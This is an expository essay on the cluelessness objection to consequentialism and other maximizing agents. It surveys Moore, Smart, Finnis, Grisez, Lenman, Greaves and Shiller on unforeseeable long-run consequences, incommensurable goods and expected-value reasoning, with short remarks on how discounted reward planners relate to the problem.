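# Cluelessness about long-run consequences as an objection to maximizing agents

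## What does a maximizing agent need to know about the future?

In moral philosophy, an agent is clueless when it cannot tell which of its options would have better consequences overall, including consequences centuries away. Philosophers raise cluelessness chiefly as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. The objection extends to any maximizing agent, meaning a person or machine that chooses the option with the highest total, or highest expected total, on some measure of value. It dates back to at least 1903, and its main modern versions come from the legal philosopher John Finnis and the moral philosophers James Lenman and Hilary Greaves, whose claims differ considerably.

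### One patient and what comes after

A doctor sees a man of thirty with a burst appendix. If she operates, he almost certainly lives, and if she sends him home, he almost certainly dies. The near effects of operating are easy to list: he survives, his wife still has a husband, and the hospital has one fewer bed for a week. A month later he returns to his job, so the person who would have replaced him takes work in another city. Two years later he has a daughter. To know whether the operation made the world better in the end, the doctor would have to know what the daughter and her children do with their lives. She would also have to know what would have happened if the man had died, a stranger had taken his job, and the daughter had never been born.

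The consequences would spread even without the daughter, because the doctor's patient will delay or hurry other people for another forty years. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) traces this effect from a much smaller act, helping an old lady across a road. The helper and the lady reach every later point of their journeys at slightly different times, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The help is therefore an identity-affecting act, one that changes which people will later exist. Its consequences include every difference between what the new child does and what the other child would have done.

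Consequentialists have mostly used "consequences" in the widest sense, which includes the distant effects of the doctor's act. Vallentyne (2006), in *Consequentialism*, imagines someone who helps a child with her homework. The child becomes President and averts a nuclear war, and a certain island therefore still exists a thousand years later. The island's survival is a consequence of the help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes a narrower reading, which borrows the legal notion of proximate cause. On this reading, giving a woman steak knives does not cause her husband's death if she later chooses to stab him with one. An agent who counted only proximate effects could stop predicting early. But the entry describes the idea as undeveloped and far from the consequentialist tradition, which counts everything for which the act is a causally necessary condition.

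### Actual outcomes, expected outcomes and procedures

A consequentialist who tells the doctor to "do what is best" might mean any of several things, and what the doctor needs to know depends on which of them the consequentialist means.

The most literal meaning is that the right act is the one whose consequences will in fact be best. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives this as the standard statement of objective consequentialism, with long-term consequences counted alongside immediate ones. Two computer scientists, Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write it as a formula:

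$$a^* = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\arg\max}\; v(c_a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of acts open to the agent, $c_a$ is everything that follows if the agent does $a$, and $v$ gives the value of those consequences. The expression "arg max" means the act whose consequences have the highest value, and $a^*$ denotes that act.

If acts are judged by their actual outcomes, a sensible act can turn out to be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident that kills the teenager. By this standard, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians (consequentialists who measure value by well-being) accept this and add that she deserves no blame. Others conclude that rightness depends on what it was reasonable to expect.

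The usual way to make "reasonable to expect" exact is expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid a)\, v(c)$$

The sum runs over every possible course of consequences $c$, and $p(c \mid a)$ is the probability of that course if the agent does $a$. Card and Smith first take this probability to be the true chance, fixed by the universe, which no agent has access to. Greaves instead uses the agent's credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, at the time of decision. An agent could act on the formula only if it uses credences, so from here on "expected value" means expected value calculated with credences.

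Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, describes a case that illustrates the formula. A dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. The fates of two other prisoners, Jones and Wilson, each depend on that decision and a separate coin toss, whose result the visitor will never learn. If a prisoner's coin lands heads, he shares Smith's fate, and if it lands tails, he gets the opposite.

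| Result of the two tosses | Probability | Lives saved if the visitor spares Smith | Lives saved if the visitor does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both others share Smith's fate | 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| One of them shares it | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither shares it | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected number | | 2 | 1 |

Sparing Smith has the higher expected value, although one time in four it leaves fewer people alive. The visitor can foresee what his choice will do to one life but not to the other two, yet the choice is still clear. It is clear because the coins give him no reason to think either option is better for Jones and Wilson. Norcross thinks it would be just as clear with seven million other prisoners. He concedes that real agents do not work only with probabilities of one and one half, and much of the later dispute is about whether the far future is enough like a row of fair coins.

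Most consequentialists offer a criterion of rightness, a statement of what makes an act right whether or not anybody can tell in advance that it is, rather than a decision procedure for agents to follow when they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but the golfer need not calculate with them. It cites the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick as denying that people should calculate all the consequences before acting. Vallentyne recommends rules of thumb (don't kill, don't steal, don't lie), with explicit calculation kept for unusual cases. He holds that this adequately answers the objection that nobody could know all the consequences of an act for all time.

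Rules of thumb save a maximizing agent from endless calculation, but they don't clearly solve the problem of unknown long-run consequences. A consequentialist adopts a rule because following it produces better results than following some other rule, and those results include all the consequences, however distant. If nobody can say whether saving this patient is for the best in the long run, it is not obvious how anybody can say whether a general practice of saving patients is. Hospital records show only what the practice has done so far.

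### The planner's sum

The doctor makes one choice. Many agents, including a good number of machines, make a long series of them, each of which alters the situation in which the next one arises. For such an agent it is convenient to split the value of the future into steps. A sequential planner chooses its actions so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $t$ is the step number, with $t = 0$ being the present, and $r_t$ is the value received at step $t$. Because the planner is uncertain how things will unfold, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the expected value of the bracketed expression. The planning horizon $H$ is how far into the future the agent counts the consequences of its choices. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each further step into the future.

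At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, and at $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Between these values, a reward's weight falls exponentially with delay. Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 counts for about 37 if it is a hundred steps away, and for about 0.004 if it is a thousand steps away.

Card and Smith arrive at a sum of this kind, with no horizon, by trying to formalize a question from moral philosophy, how to choose the best set of rules for acting. They point out that, given a finite set of states and actions, their formula is equivalent to a Markov decision process. That is the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions bring reward. The two fields share this mathematics but fill in the symbols differently. An engineer sets $r_t$, $\gamma$ and $H$ to suit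 a task, while a traditional consequentialist lets $r_t$ stand for everything good or bad that happens anywhere, sets $\gamma$ to 1 and continues the sum forever.

Every formula so far ranks the agent's options, but only if the numbers that go in are definite enough. They may not be, because the evidence may fail to single out one probability, or two kinds of good may have no common measure. The comparison between two options can then be indeterminate, meaning that nothing settles whether one is better or they are equally good. This is different from a tie. If two treatments are equally good, making one slightly cheaper makes it the better choice, but an indeterminate comparison may stay indeterminate after the same change. Indeterminacy also differs from ignorance, where there is an answer but the doctor doesn't know it.

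### Why the instruction to maximize leaves an agent exposed

Suppose a doctor's only instruction were to get a patient through the night. By morning she would know whether she had succeeded. She wouldn't need to know what the patient's great-grandchildren will do, because it would have no bearing on her task.

Automated lending gives a similar contrast. Researchers on fairness in machine learning have proposed testing whether a lending system approves the same share of applicants who would repay in each social group. A bank can check this with data on who repaid. Card and Smith object that such tests cover only the applicants and immediate results (in effect, a discount factor of 0), and make one statistical property the only thing of value. A loan may transform a family or ruin it, and the test measures neither effect. This is a fair criticism of the test as a guide to what is good, but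 the same narrowness lets a bank determine whether its system passes.

An agent that maximizes good consequences is instructed to count all effects, so it needs a reason from within its theory to leave any out. The omitted effects might be too small to matter, or as likely to favour one option as the other. The agent's inability to foresee them does not by itself establish either. It needs to assume what Greaves calls non-reversal, namely that adding in all the unforeseeable effects would not overturn the verdict that the foreseeable ones support.

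### Moore and Smart

G. E. Moore saw that consequentialism needs this assumption, and he openly admitted how little he had to support it. In chapter 5 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he held that to prove an action is a duty, one must know everything it will affect "throughout an infinite future", how valuable all of that is, and the same for every possible alternative. Nobody knows this, so ethics cannot supply a list of duties. Moore settled for the humbler task of showing which of the few alternatives likely to occur to people will produce the most good.

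Moore found even the humbler task very hard. He observed that no reasonable person is guided by a forecast that goes beyond a few centuries, and that most are satisfied with a balance of good over some years, months or days. Such a choice is rational only if there is reason to think that later effects will not generally reverse that balance. Moore held that knowing nothing of the far future does not make it even probably right to go by the near one. He suggested instead that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same anyway, while the act's own effects shrink to trifling changes over a wide area. He said only that this "might, perhaps" be shown, and added that without a proof nobody has rational grounds for calling one alternative even probably right. He begins the next section of *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* by assuming the point.

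Seventy years later the assumption still had no proof. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973), J. J. C. Smart, who defended utilitarianism, considered the objection that nobody can picture a total future that stretches to infinity. He replied that the future does not stretch that far, since all sentient life on earth will eventually die out, and that remote consequences in any case approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

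Smart immediately saw an exception to his claim that the effects of an action dwindle like ripples on a pond. If Adam and Eve are deciding whether to have children, all of human history depends on their choice. They can decide without assuming that remote effects dwindle, provided there is some reason to think that every generation will be more happy than not. Smart thought ordinary parents could usually ignore remote effects. If they have no distant descendants, other people will presumably have more, since ecological forces will set the size of the population, and there is no reason to expect one family's descendants to be happier than another's. This last point concerns the evidence for whether remote effects are good or bad, while the ripple claim concerns their size, so the point could be true even if the effects were enormous. Smart did not distinguish the two arguments, and later writers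 have had to separate them.

He also admitted that he did "not know how to prove" the postulate, and warned that without it, any theory that includes a duty of beneficence would be in trouble too. Greaves finds the postulate implausible because our actions affect who is conceived. Norcross also sees no good reason to believe it, but denies that consequentialists need it.

Moore and Smart both took the difficulty to be a lack of knowledge, with each option having a true total value that people are badly placed to estimate. A critic could deny that any such total exists, in which case better forecasting would not help. It is also an open question how much follows from our ignorance of the long run. *The Cluelessness Objection*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, asks separately whether this ignorance makes the theory unworkable and whether it is a reason to think the theory false.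 It is not clear that an artificial planner inherits the problem, which arose for people trying to do the most good. The planner works from a reward, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a horizon $H$ that somebody chose, and it may forecast far better than people do. If it does inherit the problem, an obvious remedy to try is lowering $H$ or $\gamma$ until the untraceable part of the future counts for little or nothing in the sum. The planner would then have a definite answer, though perhaps to a narrower question than the consequentialist's.

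## What does Finnis say about consequences that have no natural end?

Finnis (2011), in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, denies that the consequences of an act have a total value to estimate. His argument has barely changed since the book first appeared in 1980. He takes consequentialists to tell people to choose the act, or adopt the rule, that will yield "the greatest net good on the whole and in the long run". He calls this instruction "not so much false as senseless".

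Finnis makes three claims in support, which need separate treatment because one can be true while another is false. The first is that the goods at stake have no common measure, so there is no net good to maximize. The second is that assessing the alternatives would never end. The third is that when people do reach an answer, it comes from something they already wanted rather than from the calculation.

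### Goods without a common measure

Finnis builds his ethics on basic goods, the irreducible aspects of human well-being that give people reasons to act. In 1980 he listed seven: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (roughly, bringing one's feelings and conduct into line with good judgment) and religion. In the 2011 Postscript he added marriage and counted aesthetic appreciation as a kind of knowledge. Whatever the exact list, the argument depends on there being several such goods and no single scale for ranking them.

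Finnis thinks adding up consequences would make sense if human beings had one well-defined goal, or if all their goals had some common factor such as the satisfaction of desire. He rejects both ideas. People flourish in inexhaustibly many ways, and he sees no reason to give equal credit to one person's desire to keep others ignorant and another's love of knowledge. A theorist who excludes the first desire as sick has made a moral judgment before the counting starts. Finnis doesn't accept enjoyment as the common factor either. He says, in effect, that I can compare how much I want tea with how much I want coffee, but I can't compare either with wanting to be a good father. He also doubts that pain is a low level of pleasure in the way that cold is a low level of heat, and without that assumption nobody can subtract pain from pleasure.

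His comparison is with trying to add the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. All three are quantities, and one can ask "How much?" of each. One can also invent a conversion between them, say by counting square inches and ounces alike as units. But Finnis points out that adopting a system of weights and measures is nothing like calculating within one. Two imaginary books show why this matters:

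| | Page area | Mass | Total, using square inches and ounces | Total, using square centimetres and kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 50 sq in | 20 oz | 70 | 323.1 |
| Book B | 40 sq in | 35 oz | 75 | 259.1 |

Book B has the larger total in one system of units and Book A in the other, and both sums are correct. Nothing about the books determines how many ounces a square inch should count for. But if Book A had both the larger page and the greater mass, its total would be larger in any units. Finnis accepts this kind of comparison. For example, a remedy that relieves pain and heals is better than one that only relieves pain.

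In the 1980 text, Finnis left open the possibility that amounts of a single good could be added up. He rejected it in the Postscript, because even two instances of the same good, such as a holiday at the beach and a holiday in the mountains, each have some appeal that the other lacks. He also cites his *Fundamentals of Ethics* (1983) for the point that basic goods are aspects of distinct persons, none of whom is a mere means to another's well-being. This puts even Norcross's table of prisoners in doubt as a measure of value, since it adds up lives.

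This argument does not depend on how distant the consequences are. In section V.7 of the book, Finnis says that even consequences people can foresee as certain have no common measure. If the doctor had complete and accurate histories of the next thousand years with and without the operation, Finnis would still deny that she could total the good in either.

Finnis has a further complaint, which would stand even if the goods did have a common measure. "Maximize good" might mean the largest total, the highest average, the most for whoever is worst off, or equal amounts for everybody. Finnis compares the slogan "the greatest good of the greatest number" to a prize for writing the most essays in the shortest time, which doesn't settle whether the winner is the person who brings three tomorrow or the one who brings twelve next week. The choice of meaning matters for the doctor, whose patient will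 have a daughter, because an extra person can raise the total and lower the average. But a consequentialist can say which meaning is intended. Finnis replies that the goal of maximizing gives no reason to pick one meaning over another. That may be true, but the instruction is no longer senseless once someone has specified what it means.

### Could anyone knowingly choose the lesser good?

Finnis argues by elimination, rejecting one candidate for a common measure after another, so a better candidate could still turn up. Germain Grisez, the American Catholic philosopher from whom he takes much of his ethical theory, tried to show that none ever will. Grisez (1977), in *Choice and Consequentialism*, argues that a person deliberates only because two incompatible possibilities both attract him, and that he chooses either one for the good it promises. If the goods have a common measure and he sees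 that one option promises more, he has all the reasons to take it that he has to take the other, plus one more. He has no reason to prefer the lesser option, so he cannot deliberately choose it. But a moral theory has to allow that people sometimes do wrong deliberately, and on this account nobody could. Grisez concludes that "greater good" has no definite meaning until the person has chosen.

Robert McKim and Peter Simpson reply that people often choose what they believe to be worse. Their example is Jane, a utilitarian who judges that giving her money to the poor would do the most good, but buys a second house instead. Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, answer that she might well do this on an urge, but she could not buy the house for a reason while knowing that the gift is "unqualifiedly" better. If she has a reason, the house must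 offer something that the gift does not, however great the gift's benefits, such as family holidays and a closer relationship with her husband. Boyle and colleagues therefore regard the two options as different, with neither unqualifiedly greater.

This argument depends heavily on the word "include". Boyle and colleagues hold that by the logic of measurement a greater good includes whatever it is greater than. That is true of the remedy that heals as well as relieving pain, but not of measured things in general. A seven-kilogram dog outweighs a five-kilogram cat without containing the cat. Similarly, a consequentialist can say that saving twenty strangers outweighs Jane's holidays and agree that the holidays are a real benefit she loses by giving. Jane then still has a reason to buy the house, but a weaker one than her reason to give. So the argument shows that in a hard choice neither option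 contains everything good about the other, but it shows that they have no common measure only if we already accept that measuring works by containment.

### An assessment that could never end

Finnis makes the claim about endlessness in one short paragraph of section V.6. Consequentialists ask agents to choose the act that will produce more net good than any alternative, but an agent has innumerable alternatives. Finnis writes that a genuine assessment of them "could never end, and could begin anywhere", and concludes that it should never begin.

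Here the alternatives, rather than the consequences, have no end. The doctor can operate now, or in ten minutes, or with a different anaesthetic, or she can leave the hospital and spend the evening raising money for a clinic abroad. Finnis calls consequences innumerable only in section V.7, and only in passing, while arguing that one should never choose directly against a basic good. He imagines somebody killing an innocent man to save hostages, and describes the hostages' release as one of an "innumerable multitude of incommensurable consequences" of the killing. A little later he observes that every choice has unsought side effects. A scholar, for instance, does not save the lives he could have saved as a doctor. Finnis says, also in passing, that the consequences of such side effects are "incalculable".

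Having innumerable alternatives does not stop anyone from comparing two of them. If operating is better than sending the man home, then the doctor should not send him home, whatever else she might do with her evening. Moore's humbler task was of this kind. Even finding the best of infinitely many options need not mean going through them one by one. A farmer with 40 metres of fence can enclose a rectangle of any width $w$ between 0 and 20 metres, and its area is

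$$w(20 - w) = 100 - (w - 10)^2$$

This is largest when $w$ is 10, so the farmer can find the best of infinitely many pens with one line of algebra. Some sets of options, however, have no best member. For example, if an agent may name any number and will receive that many happy days, a larger number would always be better. Finnis gives no reason to think that ordinary choices are like that.

The words "could begin anywhere" suggest a better argument. A real agent must stop at some point, and if it looks at options one at a time, the best it has found by then depends on where it started. A maximizer can answer that thinking takes time and effort, so one should stop when the likely gain from considering another option no longer justifies them. This requires guessing about unexamined options, and the guess may be poor. But that difficulty comes from the agent's limitations, and Finnis says explicitly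 that he means more than this. On his view, the arbitrariness would remain even if we could overcome human limitations.

What about consequences that go on forever? Here the question is whether a sum of infinitely many terms has a value, and often it does. Let $d_t$ be the amount by which operating makes year $t$ better than not operating would have. If the difference is 1 in the first year and halves every year after that, then

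$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} d_t = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = 2$$

The operation has effects in every future year and still makes the world better by a definite amount. Not every pattern of effects gives a definite total. If operating makes one year better by 1, the next worse by 1, and so on, the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0. Even if the effects dwindle towards nothing, as Smart supposed they do, their total may not be finite, because $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots$ grows without limit. The total of some series, such as $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots$, depends on the order in which the terms are added.

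Whether an act's effects over an endless future have a total therefore depends on how those effects develop, which Finnis does not discuss in either section. He would object that no $d_t$ is a number. That may be right, but this objection restates the claim about common measures, and it applies to a single year as much as to an infinite series.

Finnis could have argued instead that the future is open. Later people will make free choices that nobody has made yet, so perhaps there is no fact about where an act will lead. Neither V.6 nor V.7 contains this argument. In V.7 Finnis mentions that expected benefits may depend on another person's free decision, but he uses the point to separate an act from its consequences, "however 'certainly foreseeable' they may be". He comes closest in the Postscript, where he says that a later essay of his draws attention to choice's capacity "to create a new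 world", and to the lack of any objective theory of probabilities or of how to weigh them against values. The lack of such a theory would be a serious problem for expected value, which needs both probabilities and a way to weigh them against values, but Finnis mentions these points without arguing for them. The parts of the Postscript that draw on *Fundamentals of Ethics* and on *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), which he wrote with Boyle and Grisez, do not supply the missing argument.

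### Where the answers come from

People do finish such calculations. Finnis says this is because they had already set their hearts on something, such as greater national wealth through collective farming, an end to a war, or re-election. They dwell on "the" good consequences of getting it and "the" bad consequences of failing. The calculation then yields the quickest or cheapest way to get it. His examples of the results include the liquidation of the farmers, the firebombing of civilians, and the obstruction of justice. Someone who focused on other alternatives, on later effects, or on the lives the victims might have had could condemn all of these acts on consequentialist grounds. Finnis thinks the condemnation would be just as senseless as the defence. In his view, the conclusion always comes from something outside the calculation, such as a strong desire, a fixed objective, the conventions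 of a group, or sound moral principles.

An agent that looks to the long run is especially free to decide how far to look and whose lives to follow. The doctor stops at her patient's recovery, and an insurer might stop at the end of the policy year.

Grisez similarly argues that the consequentialist takes weights for the various goods from his own earlier commitments, projects them onto the options, and then treats them as facts he has discovered. His phrase "greater good" means only "the good which anyone with my previous commitments would prefer". In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez (1983) gives the more domestic example of a man wondering whether to divorce his wife and marry his young secretary. He can settle the matter by his marriage vows, or he can abandon them and tell himself that, on the whole and in the long run, a divorce best serves the personal growth of all concerned.

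Boyle and colleagues mention that some consequentialists have defended American nuclear deterrence, and others have condemned it, by weighing the same kinds of good and bad consequences. We would expect this if prior commitments determined their conclusions, but also if nobody knew how likely deterrence was to prevent a war or to start one. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case where people agreed on every forecast, still disagreed about which outcome was better, and had no way to settle it. The historical examples in V.6 are not like this, since the parties also disagreed about the facts.

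"Always" is also too strong. Somebody who visited Norcross's dictator wanting Smith dead would still find that sparing Smith saves more lives on average. Finnis could reply that saving lives is itself a definite objective, fixed before the counting began, and on his own terms he would be right. But then the result of a calculation can go against what a person wants once he has accepted an objective, and the complaint is only that the objective did not come from the calculation.

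### What Finnis keeps

Finnis accepts some calculation. Efficiency is the sixth of his nine requirements of practical reasonableness, and he lists many comparisons that he thinks people can and should make. Stunning somebody is less bad than wounding him, which is less bad than maiming him, which is less bad than killing him. Basic goods such as life come before merely instrumental ones such as property. Where there is a proper market, people can use prices to compare costs and profits. Cost-benefit analysis can help somebody with a definite objective choose between techniques for reaching it.

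Finnis thinks a framework of commitments makes the wider comparisons possible. Somebody who has chosen a life of scholarship, or a country that has resolved on war, has brought the goods into some relation with each other and can then often measure advantages and disadvantages. The philosopher G. J. Warnock was not much impressed by the difficulty of comparing one person's happiness with another's, since people do somehow make such comparisons. Finnis replies that they do so within a framework that maximizing did not supply. Grisez adds that an efficient means to a good end may still be wrong, as Gandhi thought guerrilla warfare was, even in the cause of freeing his own people.

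Finnis rejects consequentialism, but he says that nobody should ignore foreseeable consequences or look no further than their own good intentions. The law requires "reasonable foresight", and he thinks social commitments and moral judgments set the limits of that foresight almost entirely, with little role for calculation. He allows a person to disregard many side effects, subject to other requirements such as fairness. He rejects the "heroic but absurd burden" of being responsible for net good overall.

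Grisez rejects the same burden on religious grounds. Christians who believe in providence hold that God permits evil only to draw good from it, so anything they succeed in doing must turn out for the best overall. If the overall result also determined what was right, a sensible rule would be "If in doubt about what is right, try anything." He concludes that the theory confuses human responsibility with God's. The argument has no force against someone who doesn't believe in providence, but it explains why these writers are so willing to leave the overall outcome of history to God.

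So the doctor may operate without knowing what the man's grandchildren will do. Medicine is her commitment, his life is a definite objective, and she can foresee that surgery will probably save it.

### If the goods are comparable after all

Many philosophers reject the claim that the basic goods have no common measure, or deny that as much follows from it as Finnis supposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* separates two ideas that he treats as one. Liberty and equality may be incommensurable because nobody can reduce their value to a common measure. Two careers, such as law and philosophy, are incomparable if neither seems at least as good as the other. Incommensurability does not obviously imply incomparability. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, goes further, arguing that no two bearers of value are incomparable and that there are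 more ways of comparing things than people commonly suppose.

Extreme cases support the critics. A discussion on the University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities* page considers a thirty-second chat in a coffee house and a lifelong friendship. If instances of a basic good have no common measure, the friendship is not better than the chat, which is very hard to believe. Finnis could reply that the friendship includes everything the chat offers and more, as the better remedy does. But the friendship doesn't include that particular chat with that particular stranger, so he would have to treat a pleasant half-minute with one person as equal to a pleasant half-minute with another, which looks a lot like measuring.

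The critics suggest that natural lawyers such as Finnis could fall back on the claim that goods are commensurable but extremely hard to compare. If Finnis accepted this, "greatest net good" would have a meaning, and he would have to drop the charge of senselessness.

Even if Chang is right that any two outcomes are comparable, Finnis's objection would keep some force, because a maximizing agent needs more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a doctor ranks full recovery above recovery with a permanent loss of speech, and both above death. One operation guarantees the loss of speech. Another gives a 70 per cent chance of full recovery and a 30 per cent chance of death. If the three outcomes are worth 100, 80 and 0, the safe operation has an expected value of 80 and the risky one 70. If they are worth 100, 60 and 0, which fits the same ranking, the safe one drops to 60 and the risky one is better.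 So somebody still has to say how much better one outcome is than another before anyone can calculate which operation to choose. The doctor might settle this by asking her patient what risk of death he would accept to keep his speech, but nobody can ask that sort of question about two versions of the next thousand years.

The remark that the consequences of side effects are incalculable also still holds, but it now means that there is a real total we don't know, which was Moore's difficulty in 1903. Finnis adds little here because he thought there was no sum, so he had no need to ask how large the unseen consequences are compared with the visible ones, or whether they might cancel out.

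## Does Lenman show that hidden consequences swamp the visible ones?

James Lenman asks both questions in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He supposes that an act's consequences have a total value, and argues that people see far too little of that total to know which acts are right. He calls consequences visible if the agent can know about them, and invisible otherwise.

### The bandit and the pregnant woman

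Lenman sets one of his cases in what is now southern Germany, in 100 BC. A bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everybody except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he finds hiding in a house that his men are about to burn. On a compassionate whim, he spares her. Lenman then supposes that Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so Hitler's millions of victims are Richard's victims too, and by consequentialist standards perhaps Richard should have killed Angie.

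The family connection is less far-fetched than it sounds, because most people of Angie's time who have any twentieth-century descendants probably have Hitler among them. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, points out that a family tree going back a hundred generations has $2^{100}$ places in its top row, or about a million trillion trillion. Far too few people were alive to fill them once each, so many must appear more than once. Descendants can multiply in the same way. If everybody has two children on average, one extra person has four grandchildren, eight great-grandchildren and, after 33 generations, more than eight billion descendants, though in practice the lines would merge long before that.

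Lenman needs only the claim that vastly more depended on Richard's whim than one woman's life. The story gives no evidence that mercy was a mistake, because if Richard had killed Angie, other people would have lived in place of Hitler and her other descendants, and one of them might have been worse.

### From conception to cluelessness

A handout for an ethics course, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), sets out Lenman's argument in steps. In slightly plainer words, they are:

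1. Identity-affecting acts, and acts that help to cause them, normally have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts, such as killing, are plainly identity-affecting, and a very large number of trivial acts help to cause identity-affecting ones.
3. What anybody can foresee of these acts' results is therefore only "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything they bring about.
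4. According to consequentialism, an act is right if it in fact turns out better than any alternative.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.

The argument then returns to Hitler, this time as an agent. When he initiated the Holocaust, he changed which people would later be born, on a huge scale. It follows from step 5 that a consequentialist can't tell whether he acted wrongly. But everybody can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

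Step 3 doesn't follow just because different people will exist. As Shiller notes, one population could replace another and behave in much the same way. The handout raises a similar doubt about whether the Holocaust depended on Hitler's birth, since somebody else might have led Germany to the same crimes.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves makes a case for step 3 that doesn't need any famous villains. She compares everything one child does in life with everything a different child would have done. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the two lives came out so nearly equal in value that the difference was smaller than the benefit of helping one old lady across a road. Adding more children makes the coincidence harder to believe, although many of the differences cancel. Greaves supports this with a theorem about random walks. Suppose an act has $n$ separate effects, each of which makes the world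 better or worse by one unit, with equal probability and independently of the others. The typical size of the net effect is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

If $n$ is a trillion, this comes to about 800,000. More than 99.9999 per cent of the effects have cancelled, but the remainder is still 800,000 times as large as a visible benefit of one unit. Greaves concludes that nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another. So if rightness depends on actual consequences and the hidden effects persist, Lenman is right that they swamp the visible ones.

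A consequentialist could avoid this by counting only proximate effects, but the handout gives another awkward case besides the steak knives. If another person's free choice breaks the chain of consequences, the reasons for giving to famine relief might depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine, and most people don't think they do.

### Do the effects die away?

Moore suggested that an act's effects shrink to trifles because later events depend more and more on other circumstances. Shiller finds Lenman's rebuttal convincing as far as it goes, because an event can result from many acts and still be highly sensitive to each. A conception, for example, requires particular parents at a particular moment, so it depends on everything that delayed either of them that day. Shiller suggests that Moore may not have appreciated how such changes multiply, since he wrote before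 anybody understood much genetics.

Shiller nevertheless thinks that Moore's conclusion is true, for a reason Lenman set aside. Lenman compared two determinate futures, one for each act, because he thought that genuine chance would only make things harder for consequentialists. By genuine chance Shiller means that the laws of nature themselves leave open which way an event will go, not just that we can't predict it. In a world like that, an act closes off some futures and leaves a vast number of others open, so its effect on history is its effect on the probabilities of various kinds of future.

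Shiller measures this with a "probability shift", which is half the sum of the changes in probability, ignoring signs, across the kinds of future that matter. If a way of tossing a fair coin makes it land heads 60 per cent of the time, the shift is $(0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1$. Buying a certain brand of cereal would have massive effects if it shifted the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, but not if the shift were $10^{-20}$.

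One of Shiller's examples shows how such a shift can fade. One coin lands heads 98 per cent of the time, and another lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Somebody tosses the first coin until it lands tails, then tosses the second until it lands heads, then goes back to the first, and so on. The probability that the hundredth toss lands heads is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.96)^{100} \approx 0.508$$

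If the sequence had begun with the other coin, the probability would have been about 0.492. So the choice of starting coin changes the probability by 96 percentage points on the first toss, but by less than two percentage points on the hundredth. Shiller gives a figure below 0.01, which matches the distance from an even chance. By the thousandth toss, the difference is about $2 \times 10^{-18}$.

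Shiller applies this to history by treating the futures that an act leaves open as a large sample of all the futures that were open before. Two large random samples from one population resemble each other. For example, two polls of ten million randomly chosen voters each will get nearly the same result. An act's sample of futures would be far larger than any poll. Shiller estimates that a quintillion human lives, with each second of each life rated from −2,000 to 2,000, could add up to about $10^{31}$ different totals. A pack of cards has about $10^{67}$ orders. If each order led to a different future, one fair shuffle would leave open about $10^{36}$ futures for every possible total. Even if the futures differed in value by around a quintillion lives, the averages of two independent random samples of $10^{67}$ futures would typically differ by less than a trillionth of one life.

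But the sample isn't drawn at random, because the act, the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world fix which futures remain. Shiller claims only that these futures are distributed as if they had been drawn at random, and gives three reasons. First, an act affects the far future through coincidences with other events, as one die affects the others in a shaken cup. Second, the events in between have as much power to redirect history as the act had. Third, any bias would have to survive in very different histories, including some in which Rome never gives way to successor kingdoms and others in which Manichaeanism overtakes Christianity in Europe. On this account, Richard's mercy made Hitler himself possible, but hardly changed the probability that somebody just like him would come to power.

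These are good reasons to expect that most acts have no lasting bias, but a large sample of futures can't justify that assumption. Every future that follows from an act contains whatever the act changed, so the futures are not independent as voters are. If saving a patient makes the world slightly more crowded in every future, averaging over more futures won't remove the crowding. Shiller restricts the claim to routine acts with no foreseeable long-term tendency, and defines "effectively random" by what an observer should expect before knowing the details. That is already close to assigning equal probabilities for lack of evidence, which Lenman disputes. The argument also needs real indeterminism. If the laws are deterministic, Richard's choice settles whether Hitler exists, so its influence has not faded. If they are not, it is unclear whether there is any fact about what would have happened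 had he chosen otherwise, and Hájek finds it startling to assume that there is.

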